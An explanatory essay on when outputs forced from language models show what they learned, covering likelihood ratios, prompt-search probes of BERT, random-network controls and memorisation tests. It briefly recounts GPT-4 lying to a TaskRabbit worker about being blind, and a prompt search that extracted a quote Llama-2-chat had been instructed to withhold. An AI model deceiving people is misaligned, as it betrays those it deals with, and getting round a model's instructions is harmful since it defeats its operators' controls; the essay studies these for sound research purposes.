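# When outputs forced from a language model count as evidence of what it knows

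## What an elicited output is evidence of

In research on language models, elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out content or skill that a model does not show by default. Safety evaluators use it to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and publishers have used it to argue that a company trained a model on their articles. Both obtain a text and make a claim about where it came from. That claim needs separate support, because a language model under enough pressure will also produce things it never learned.

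### How a model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the network predicts well what comes next, and after that they stay fixed. When someone gives the model a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could follow. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay on copyright and memorisation, gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" highest.

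Sampling picks one token from those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and runs the computation again. Sampling usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. It therefore makes more sense to ask how often a model produces a given text than whether it can. A passage's generation probability is the probability that the model produces it after a particular prompt.

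Someone who wants a particular output can reword the prompt, prefill the reply, or fine-tune the model. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "Yes, the password is", and letting the model continue it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset. Of the three, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so content that appears afterwards may have come from the new data.

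Models also hallucinate, producing fluent, specific statements that are false. A model asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist, may well name a city. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses fifty questions of this kind alongside fifty matched questions about real things. An invented capital can look exactly like a remembered one, so confidence and detail are poor guides to whether an answer is based on anything the model learned.

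### Where an output can come from

The content of an elicited output may come from the model's weights, from the elicitation, or from a guess, either one that any capable model would make or a lucky one. More than one of these sources can contribute to the same sentence.

When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over articles that its models had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the elicitation was to blame. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert the number to binary and then to English, you can find the newspaper's lead article for that day, and he asked whether the newspaper should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply with a simpler example, a "model" that returns its prompt unchanged. It can "generate" any article but has memorised none of them, because all of the information was in the prompt. They argue that the newspaper's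 examples differ because the model continued with article text that was not in the prompt.

Real models can behave like the echo device. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and then a parody about a diner that they had written for the test. It repeated both equally well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on OLMo 2 32B Instruct in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages from outside the training data. The model repeated both sets at equal rates. Success at repeating a passage is therefore no evidence of whether the passage was in the training data.

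A prompt can supply the text that a model outputs without containing it in readable form. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only an artificial input, the list of numbers that stands for one token, until the model reproduces an arbitrary chosen text from it. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) recounts related work in which a single such input was enough for up to 1,568 tokens, several pages of prose. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that the frozen network limits how much an input can hold, so the model still matters. But it is acting as a decoder for the particular text that the optimiser has put into the input.

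People can also supply an answer without noticing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares some current AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace replayed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, had similarly been responding to its trainer's breathing. The paper's AI example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and without a public transcript nobody can tell what other hints the model received.

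Predictability is harder to spot, because neither the prompt nor the questioner has revealed any of the output. Stock phrases, standard software code and short strings of common words can match a training document by accident. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) therefore narrows its count of reproduced text in stages, removing short matches, then code and boilerplate, then passages that occur many times in the training data. Facts can be guessable too. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for testing factual knowledge, lists a version of one popular test set that leaves out facts that are easy to guess.

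Consistency does not help much with this problem. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), language models described themselves consistently, with reliability scores of 0.8 to 0.95 between halves of the questioning, but the descriptions fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them.

Ruling out chance does not always show where a model got its output. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, contains a long random marker string that identifies the test's text if it leaks. The odds of the marker appearing by accident at any given position are about 2 in 10<sup>34</sup>, and none of 528 control texts triggered the detector. So if a model prints the marker, it has received text from the test, but that could have happened in training or because somebody pasted the files into the prompt.

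### What "present in the weights" means

Nobody can currently read a large model's contents directly, so a usable definition has to refer to a procedure. Content is present in a model's weights when some procedure recovers it from that model but does not recover comparable content from a model that never learned it. Without this comparison, even Cowen's toothpick would count as containing the content.

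An elicited output should be compared with a matched control, which can be a comparable model that never learned the content, or comparable content that the model cannot have learned, such as an article published after its training ended. The ideal comparison measures counterfactual memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition as the average accuracy on a text among models that trained on it, minus the average among models that did not, where each of many models is trained on a random subset of the data. *TRAP* (2026) calls this the cleanest reference, because whatever a model would pick up about the text from the rest of the data cancels out. Training that many models takes a lot of compute, so *TRAP* uses two, each trained on one half of the data, which gives a noisier estimate. An outsider testing a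 commercial chatbot can do neither and has to look for comparable content.

The right control also depends on the kind of content being elicited. When people say that a model "knows" something, they may mean any of at least four things.

At its narrowest, an elicited output can be evidence that the model has stored a text. A model has memorised a passage when its weights encode that specific passage, which shows as an unusually high probability of generating it. A model that can recite a page of a chemistry textbook might still fail the exercises on that page.

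A model that knows a fact should still give it when the question is reworded. Researchers have often credited a model with a fact if it fills in one blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may answer Berlin there but Hamburg when the sentence is "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". They compare this practice with philosophers' definitions of knowledge, several of which exclude lucky guesses. Crispin Sartwell excludes them because a guess is not a belief, and Robert Nozick because a guess has no justification. A decent test of whether a model knows a fact therefore includes paraphrases and some of the fact's consequences. It also needs a stricter control than a test of memorised text, since a model that never saw a particular article may have learned the same fact from many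 others.

Whether a model has a skill depends on how it performs. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. One success in a thousand attempts at a hard problem may be a fluke, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as reliably solvable only if the probability of success reaches a set minimum.

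Belief is the most demanding of the four, although a belief, unlike knowledge, can be false. Fierro and colleagues start from high confidence in a statement relative to its alternatives. Their stronger notion also requires confidence in whatever follows from the statement and in nothing that contradicts it. Producing a sentence falls a long way short of that. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can improvise a convincing gangster on request, from which nobody concludes that the actor would hurt a rival. (Criteria for belief come up again with models that researchers have deliberately trained on false facts.)

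### Weighing one output

Suppose a procedure has produced the target output. What matters is how much more probable that output was if the content is present than if it is absent:

P(output | content present, procedure) / P(output | content absent, procedure)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the elicitation procedure produces the output if the model has the knowledge, divided by the probability that it does so if the model lacks it. Multiplying the prior odds that the knowledge is present by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Both probabilities take the procedure into account because a prompt that makes the output likely whether or not the model has the knowledge will raise both.

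Suppose a suspected model yields the target in 90 of 100 tries, and before the test you thought there was a 50% chance that it contained the content. If a control yields the target in 80 of 100 tries, the ratio of the two rates is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, and the probability rises to about 53%. If the control yields it only once in 100 tries, the ratio is 90 and the probability rises to about 99%, even though the suspected model's results are the same.

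These figures treat the result as a single output. If all hundred tries were counted as independent evidence, 90 successes and 10 failures would favour "present" by about 39 to 1 even against the control that scored 80, but this assumes that every model without the content would succeed exactly 80% of the time. Another control, trained on slightly different data, might score 90, and then the result would no longer favour "present". Testing several controls addresses this problem in a way that repeating the prompt can't.

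The starting odds matter as well. If someone tries the procedure whose ratio was 90 on 1,000 passages, of which only 10 are in the weights, it will give on average nine genuine hits and about ten false ones. Each hit then has about an even chance of being genuine, but it will look almost certain if the hits are published without mentioning the other 981 passages.

### Pushing harder, and coming up empty

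A weak elicitation procedure misses some of what a model knows. Youssef and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's wording, even ones that preserve its meaning, alter models' answers, so estimates of what a model knows can vary a good deal with the prompt. Researchers therefore try to find better prompts or fine-tune the model for the test. However, an optimised prompt may encode the answer, and fine-tuning data may overlap with the test questions.

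Pushing a model harder raises one term of the ratio, the chance of an output when the content is present, and often raises the other, the chance of an output when the content is absent. The figures below are again invented and assume even starting odds.

| Procedure | Yields the target if present | Yields the target if absent | Probability of "present" after a success | Probability of "present" after a failure |
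|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Heavy pressure | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |

Asking a language model a plain question fails to bring out most of what it knows, but a correct answer is strong evidence that the model knows it. A correct answer obtained under heavy pressure is much weaker evidence, while a failure under that pressure suggests that the model doesn't know the answer.

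In practice even those failures are hard to use, because the 8% is only valid if we know that the procedure works 95% of the time when the content is present. To find that out, we would have to test it on models that certainly contain comparable content but do not show it readily, and such models are scarce. We also can't safely assume that a method's record elsewhere carries over. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for drawing truthful answers from models on questions too hard for people to check. Its datasets lacked some of the usual conveniences, such as an even balance of true and false examples, and no method did reliably well.

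Cooper and colleagues go further, arguing that failure to extract a passage is no evidence that it was missing from the training data. That is a little too strong as a general rule, because the more likely the procedure was to extract the passage if it was there, the more a failure suggests that it wasn't. But it is sound advice when nobody knows how likely the procedure was to succeed, which is nearly always. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the analogy of the scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. People found them some 275 years ago but could not unroll them without destroying them. The text was there throughout, but researchers have only recently been able to make out the letters, using scans and machine learning.

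### How much evidence is enough

The probability needed to claim that a model contains something depends on how harmful a false claim would be compared with missing a true one. If a false claim does harm F and missing a true one does harm M, the claim is worth making once the odds in its favour exceed F/M.

Suppose a safety evaluator is deciding whether to investigate a model further, and considers missing dangerous knowledge 20 times worse than a false alarm. The evaluator should then investigate if the probability that the model has such knowledge is above about 5%. Heavy pressure is a sensible choice here because a miss is the worse error. False alarms still matter, since flagging every model would give the developer no information, but more testing can usually correct them. Someone deciding whether to publicly accuse a company of training on stolen books might instead consider a false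 accusation 20 times worse than staying silent. The threshold is then about 95%, and the accuser should prefer a procedure that almost never yields comparable text from a control. Researchers on memorisation mostly share the accuser's priority. Cooper and colleagues describe a field that accepts more misses to keep false positives low, because it regards over-claiming as the worse error, and they set calibrated thresholds for verbatim text on that basis.

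So one transcript can justify another week of testing but not a headline. The 53% probability is well above the evaluator's threshold, but so was the 50% probability before the test. Courts face a similar problem. Cooper and Grimmelmann expect them to handle uncertainty about what a model contains with their ordinary tools, such as burdens of proof and expert analysis. An American civil claim generally has to be more likely true than not, and read literally, 53% is enough. A judge who heard only that figure would not learn that the control had produced the same text 80 times in 100.

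## Prompts that drew facts from an untrained network

Between 2019 and 2021, four groups of researchers measured how many facts one language model had learned, and each group reported a higher figure than the previous one. The fourth group also ran its procedure on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got correct answers from that network too.

The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence, rather than continuing a text as a chatbot does. Google trained it to do this on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Most of these experiments used a version with 110 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

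### The argument for a lower bound

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced a set of tests called LAMA. Its largest part uses facts from Wikidata, a public database that links subjects to objects through relations, as in (Dante, born-in, Florence). This part has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations. The researchers wrote one template per relation to produce prompts such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted BERT as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

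BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Petroni and colleagues called this a lower bound on what the model knows, since a better template might bring out facts that theirs had missed. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation as "works-for", where a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing even though the fact is there.

A bad template can hide a fact that BERT knows, but the score is a lower bound only if BERT never gets a fact right without knowing it. There were already reasons to doubt that it never does. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, and Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists other explanations that researchers proposed for such scores, including names that give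 the answer away and biases in the prompt. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, adds that inserting a negation or an irrelevant statement into the prompt sharply lowers BERT's accuracy.

### Searching for better prompts

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) accepted the lower bound and tried to raise it. BERT might have learned a fact from a sentence worded differently from the template, so they searched Wikipedia for phrases that connect known pairs of subjects and objects. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. This gave them up to 40 candidate prompts per relation, and they kept the ones that worked best on a set of facts that did not overlap with LAMA. They called the resulting collection LPAQA. For a person's religion, replacing "is affiliated with the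 ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised accuracy by 60 points. Overall, the best single prompts scored 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts scored 39.6%.

They also noticed that the answers were lopsided, with French making up more than half of those for "native language". When they gave every distinct answer equal weight, the score for always choosing the most common answer fell from 22.0% to 2.2%, and their best improvement shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8.

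*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses prompts that don't have to be readable English. Its program puts a few placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank. It then estimates which replacements for one of those tokens would most raise the probability of the right answers on a set of training facts, tests the best candidates, keeps the one that works best and repeats. For the genre of music that someone plays, one search produced "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid". With up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of them in LAMA, AutoPrompt reached 43.3%. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated.

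Shin and colleagues used prompts partly because the main alternative, a probe, has parameters of its own to train, so it can learn answers that are then mistaken for the model's knowledge. But a prompt that a program has fitted to a thousand facts is also trained. The researchers saw part of this danger. To stop the search from "cheating", they kept proper nouns and any answer in the training facts out of the prompts, and they acknowledged that their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

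### How OptiPrompt learns a prompt

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, built a stronger search and then asked what it had found. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in this version of BERT. AutoPrompt can only choose embeddings that belong to real tokens. OptiPrompt, the new method, can use any numbers at all. In its basic form, the prompt for a place of birth looks like this:

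Dante V₁ V₂ V₃ V₄ V₅ ___

Each V is a list of 768 adjustable numbers, so five of them give the search 3,840 numbers to set. The program inserts the subject of a training fact, runs BERT, and reads off the probability of the correct city. Over a set of n training facts it computes a loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(correct object | subject, V₁ … V₅)

The loss is small when BERT gives high probability to the right answers. The program calculates how a small change to each number would affect the loss, adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower it, and repeats this on the next batch of facts. BERT's weights stay fixed. After ten passes through 800 training facts, the program freezes the prompt and uses it for every LAMA fact of the same relation.

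The best version, which started from the embeddings of the words in the human-written template, scored 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's published prompts in the same evaluation. On the old interpretation, BERT knew at least 17.5 percentage points more of the facts in LAMA than Petroni and colleagues had found.

That interpretation assumes that knowing one fact doesn't help anyone guess another, just as learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this without BERT by giving the training facts to a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that combines how common each answer is with how often it goes with each word in the subject's name. The classifier got 24.6% of LAMA right. It had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet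 makes the Chevrolet Impala.

The classifier scored only 0.3% on capital cities, because knowing other countries' capitals doesn't help predict a new one. Optimisation also lowered accuracy on these relations, from 68.0% with human-written templates to 59.6% with OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that good prompts for capitals are rare and hard to find. Another explanation that fits the result is that much of the improvement on other relations came from the training facts.

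### Testing a network that knows nothing

To test whether a prompt can pick up patterns in the training facts, Zhong and colleagues built a network with BERT's architecture and random weights, then optimised prompts for it in the usual way. In this random-model control, the network had not been trained on any text, so any correct answer must come from the facts used to optimise the prompt. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt got 19.9% right with the random network and 50.8% with the trained BERT.

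A random network still turns each input into a fixed set of output probabilities, so the search can look for a prompt that makes "French" the most likely answer whoever the subject is. Always answering "French" gets 60% of the native languages right, and always answering "Antarctica" gets 72% of the continents right. Most of the random network's successes came from repeating one answer in this way, but a few did not. On the languages people speak, for example, it scored 25.3%, and the most common answer accounted for only 7.3 points of that.

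AutoPrompt drew no facts from the random network, but this control can miss leakage that happens with the trained model, because prompts are harder to optimise for random networks, especially when they have to consist of real tokens. With the trained BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. The prompt for a person's official position, which included "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", produced "bishop" for every subject in LAMA.

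Zhong and colleagues had anticipated this weakness and also ran a random-embedding control, adapted from control tasks for probes. It randomises the embeddings, which BERT also uses to choose its output words, but keeps the trained layers in between. The embeddings no longer carry the meanings of words, so the network cannot look up Dante, but it is easier to steer than a fully random one. AutoPrompt now got some answers right, and OptiPrompt got answers right beyond the most common one. OptiPrompt scored 45.8% on which organisation a subject belongs to, and the most common answer accounted for only 2.2 points of that. The prompt must have picked up links between parts of names and answers, much as Naive Bayes did.

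Even a readable prompt can leak in this way. One LPAQA prompt, "has the position of a ___", differs from the human-written version only by the word "a", which raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share is 27.3%.

Shin and colleagues' ban on answer words was unlikely to be enough, because a prompt can point to a word without containing it. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) reports a similar effect from adding relevant passages to LAMA questions. The passages raised accuracy from 30.4% to 41.4%, and about half of that improvement remained when the researchers blanked out the answer. Most of what remained came from passages where the answer could be reconstructed from the other words.

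The clearest case is the position that an athlete plays. Shin and colleagues had singled out this relation as a success for AutoPrompt, noting that the winning prompt contained sporting words such as "striker" and "defensive". In Zhong and colleagues' evaluation, the human-written template scored 0.5% on it and AutoPrompt scored 41.7%. OptiPrompt also scored 41.7% with the random network, by answering "midfielder". A model that knows the player is therefore about as likely to answer "midfielder" as one that knows nothing, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a 41-point rise on this relation is practically no evidence about what BERT knows.

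Later methods try to remove this bias. Youssef and colleagues describe one that makes all possible answers equally probable when the prompt has no subject. That should remove the bias toward "midfielder", but clues in the subject's name could still affect the answer.

### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues also tried to identify which facts a prompt could have learned from the training data. They fitted three models to the training facts: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with random embeddings and a BERT with entirely random weights. They fine-tuned both networks instead of prompting them, since fine-tuning finds patterns that prompts miss. They classed a LAMA fact as easy if any of the three models got it right and as hard otherwise, which gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

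| Facts tested | Human-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt's improvement over the human-written templates is 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. For AutoPrompt the figures are 26.7 and 2.4, so it was barely better than the original templates wherever the training facts didn't help. With athletes' positions, it got all 397 easy facts right and none of the 555 hard ones. (The percentages in the table are averages over relations. "Capital of", which has one easy fact, counts as much as "manufacturer", which has 791, so they are better for comparing prompts than for counting facts.)

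Some of the improvement looks real. On religion, the human-written template scored 0.6% and the LPAQA prompt scored 59.8%, a less impressive gain given that the random network scored 53.7%. But on the hard facts alone, accuracy rose from 1.4% to 35.6%, and OptiPrompt reached 53.0%. The human-written template had worded the question badly, as Jiang and colleagues had suspected.

Zhong and colleagues advise against treating correct answers on the hard facts as recall. "Hard" only means that three particular models failed, and a fourth might have found a pattern that they missed. A prompt may also exploit the training facts better when it can draw on everything else the trained BERT has learned. For example, on the hard fact "Francis Hagerup used to work in ___", LPAQA's prompt produced London, AutoPrompt's produced Copenhagen, and OptiPrompt's produced the right answer, Oslo. The right answer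 doesn't show whether BERT had stored something about Hagerup, a Norwegian prime minister, or had only associated his name with Norway while the prompt steered it towards a city where people like politicians work.

BERT may also know some of the facts that it could have guessed. It may well have learned from Wikipedia that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne, even though the name gives it away. We can't just subtract the random network's 19.9% from the trained model's 50.8%, because that would remove every fact that BERT both knew and could have guessed. The difference, 30.9%, is almost exactly what the human-written templates scored on the same reduced test (30.6%), but this doesn't show that optimisation found nothing new.

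Optimising a prompt can also hide what a model knows. When prompted for the continent where the Welsh mountain Snowdon is located, BERT predicted "Europe" with LPAQA's prompt but "Antarctica" with AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's. So a score from an optimised prompt can overstate or understate what the model knows.

The control is more useful for comparing models. A version of BERT with three times as many weights scored 52.7% with OptiPrompt, 1.9 points more than the smaller one. With random weights, the larger version did slightly worse than the smaller one (19.3% against 19.9%), so its advantage doesn't seem to come from exploiting the training facts better. Zhong and colleagues cautiously suggest that the larger BERT stores 1 or 2% more of the facts in LAMA.

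### How much a prompt can carry

Five adjustable vectors could store some statistics about midfielders and bishops. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much more a vector could hold. They put one adjustable vector in front of a text and optimised it until the frozen model correctly predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens, given the preceding tokens. The limit of 1,568 tokens mentioned earlier is their result for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights.

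Their choice of texts provided the controls. The first set came from old books that the models had probably seen in training. The second was fan fiction published after the models' release, and its limit was also 1,568 tokens, so having seen a text in training made no clear difference. The third was random words, which training would not help the models predict, but one vector still held up to 792 tokens of them. The vector supplied about 4,500 to 4,900 bits whichever kind of text it encoded. *Concept Tokens* (2026) notes that Sastre and Rosá achieved the same kind of lossless compression at around the same time.

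OptiPrompt did nothing this extreme, since it never trained on the facts in the test, but these figures suggest that its prompt had plenty of room to store answers. Specifying one word out of 21,000 takes about 14 bits. Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model that Kuratov and colleagues tested and a little larger than BERT, recovered about 400 bits from one vector. If BERT is similar, which they did not test, a single vector could specify the most common answer and a couple of dozen more words.

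Prompts made of real tokens can carry much less information. Five tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 can carry at most 74 bits, and choosing the best of 40 ready-made prompts carries just over five. Still, the added "a" shows that very little information can be enough to produce "bishop" when it is already one of the model's likely answers.

Freezing a current language model's weights does not guarantee that its answers come from those weights. *Memorilla* (2026), for example, describes a memory module that places learned vectors in front of a question so that a frozen model can answer from memories that were never part of its training.

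A single vector can probably hold more text for a larger model. One vector held 80 tokens of book text for Pythia-160M and 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B, but size isn't the only factor, since the figure for the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia was only 128. Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that *The Hobbit*, at about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 128 vectors for the 8-billion-weight Llama. They tested no larger models, so figures for today's leading models would be extrapolation. Earlier work recounted in *Progressive Cramming* also suggests that size helps, since learned input vectors came closer to matching full fine-tuning as models grew.

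Feeding a model arbitrary vectors requires access to its internals. Developers have this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model, but chatbot users can normally send only text. Each token from a vocabulary the size of Llama's carries at most 17 bits, so a short text prompt can't contain a long, unpredictable passage. Researchers have used this limit to test for memorisation by comparing the length of a prompt with the length of the text it produces.

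## Training text recovered word for word

A model asked to repeat a passage does so about as well whether or not the passage was in its training data. When Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, it perfectly copied 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the others. Such copying is not proof of memorisation, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to define memorisation in a way that excludes it.

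In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues counted a text as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely output. They acknowledged in a footnote that asking the model to repeat any sentence would make that sentence count as extractable, and that simple refinements wouldn't solve the problem, so they used only short prompts. Two years later, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues allowed any prompt that someone could write without access to the training data, which again includes requests to repeat a sentence.

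### A prompt shorter than its output

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed comparing the length of the prompt with the length of the text it produces:

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the target text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" counts a training text as memorised if it is longer than the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. The paper argues that the model must then have stored the text somehow in its weights. A request to repeat the text fails this test because the prompt contains the whole text and is therefore always longer than the output.

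Nobody can check every possible prompt, so a program searches for a short one. It starts with five random tokens and changes them to make the target more likely, much as AutoPrompt did with BERT. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails after a set number of steps, with five more. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low.

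This method can find text that a model normally withholds. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotes. It refused a plain request for one, but their search still found a short prompt that produced the quote. A test that only asked the model to finish the quote would have missed it.

Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama 2 13B. They first tried a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which the model had very probably seen many times. The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, a ratio of 1.21. They then tried a sentence the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, about imagining the worst possible scenario and then doing something about it. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so it can't have memorised this sentence. But the search found a 22-token prompt for the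 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05, so the procedure counts both as memorised.

Brunson's prompt contains several of his own words, including "worst" and "possible scenario", so part of the answer was already in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for words that the prompt and answer share, but they haven't tested it.

Shared words are probably not the only problem, because tokens are a poor measure of information. For Llama 2, each token in a prompt found by search can carry up to 15 bits, while a token of ordinary English needs far fewer because it is partly predictable. A 22-token prompt can therefore easily hold enough information to specify a 23-token sentence. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention stricter thresholds, such as how far another language model that never saw the text can compress it, but they used a threshold of 1 in their experiments.

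A change in the success criterion weakens the Brunson result. The original definition requires the target to be the model's top choice at every step. In 11 of 16 runs, however, the original program reported success with a prompt that then failed to produce the target, so Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability of at least 90% per token. For Brunson's sentence, that means at least a 9% chance of producing it in full.

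Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran controls. According to Cooper and colleagues, these were random token strings and sentences from news articles published after training, and the search never found a prompt shorter than the target. But Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the controls only on the Pythia family of models, while their main results came from Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5. Also, neither kind of control resembles a famous quotation.

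### Ranking a passage among its controls

Brunson's sentence shows that the procedure can give a false positive, but one control can't show how often it does. Cooper and colleagues' own method uses many controls, and it works like this:

1. Choose a candidate, which is the passage that the model may have memorised, and N controls, which are passages of the same kind that it cannot have trained on.
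2. Settle the procedure and the acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any results.
3. Give every passage a score for how readily the model produces it. The usual score is the generation probability. The researchers put the preceding text in the prompt, read off the probability of each token of the passage in turn, and multiply these together, so they don't need to sample anything.
4. Count how many controls score at least as high as the candidate, and calculate p.
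5. Claim that the model has memorised the candidate only if p is no higher than the chosen rate.

The formula for p is:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 999 controls and 4 of them score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, which is low enough for a false-positive rate of 1% but not 0.1%. If no control had scored that high, p would have been 0.001, so 999 controls can't support a rate stricter than 0.1%. With a single control, p can't fall below 0.5.

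Statisticians call this a conformal test. If the model never trained on the candidate, and the candidate came from the same source as the controls, then it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, and its chance of being in the top ten is 10/1,000, or 1%. The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself, and controls that tie with the candidate are ranked above it. An equivalent way to run the test at 1% is to require the candidate to beat the tenth-highest control score.

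This test doesn't require a ban on prompts that ask the model to repeat a text. Such a prompt raises the controls' scores as much as the candidate's, so the candidate doesn't stand out. The same is true of text that is easy to continue, such as "I love you" repeated many times, which caused problems for Carlini and colleagues in 2021. Prompts found by search are also allowed, but researchers then have to run the same search for every control, which would take a lot of computing.

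A p of 0.005 means that a passage absent from training would have a 0.5% chance of scoring at least this high. This is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, not the probability that the model hasn't memorised the passage. Anyone who tests many passages will also get some false positives. With 5,000 controls, a researcher who wants at most a 5% chance of making even one false claim can test no more than 250 candidates this way. The false-positive rate is also guaranteed only on average over possible sets of controls. For a target rate of 0.1% and 5,000 controls, 95% of sets would give an actual rate between 0.03% and 0.21%.

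### What the controls must have in common with the candidate

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the model hadn't trained on the candidate, swapping its score with any control's wouldn't change the joint probability of the scores. The scores don't have to be independent. For exchangeability to hold, researchers have to select controls by the same rule as the candidate. The controls should match it in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score. The model must not have trained on any of the controls.

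If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate for some other reason, the threshold will be too low and the test will have a higher false positive rate than stated. Technical abstracts would be bad controls for a romance novel, for example. Sometimes no good match exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so researchers testing an existing one would have to use other mysteries as controls and say so.

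Contamination has the opposite effect. A control is contaminated if the model trained on it or on nearly identical text. Such controls tend to score high, which raises the threshold and hides real memorisation. Choosing recent text helps but isn't enough, because new articles and books quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues checked 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated after a model's training data ended and found 12 that contained older text. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorised training passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the controls allowed.

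A positive result is still good evidence if a few controls are contaminated, but not if the controls are poorly matched to the candidate. A critic of a memorisation claim should therefore look mainly for differences between the candidate and the controls.

### Short matches and long ones

The Wikipedia passages come from an experiment on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 training passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 controls from 2024 entries. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. Then they checked whether the next 10 or 50 tokens matched the passage exactly.

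| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages continued exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Ratio of the two | about 4 | about 18 |

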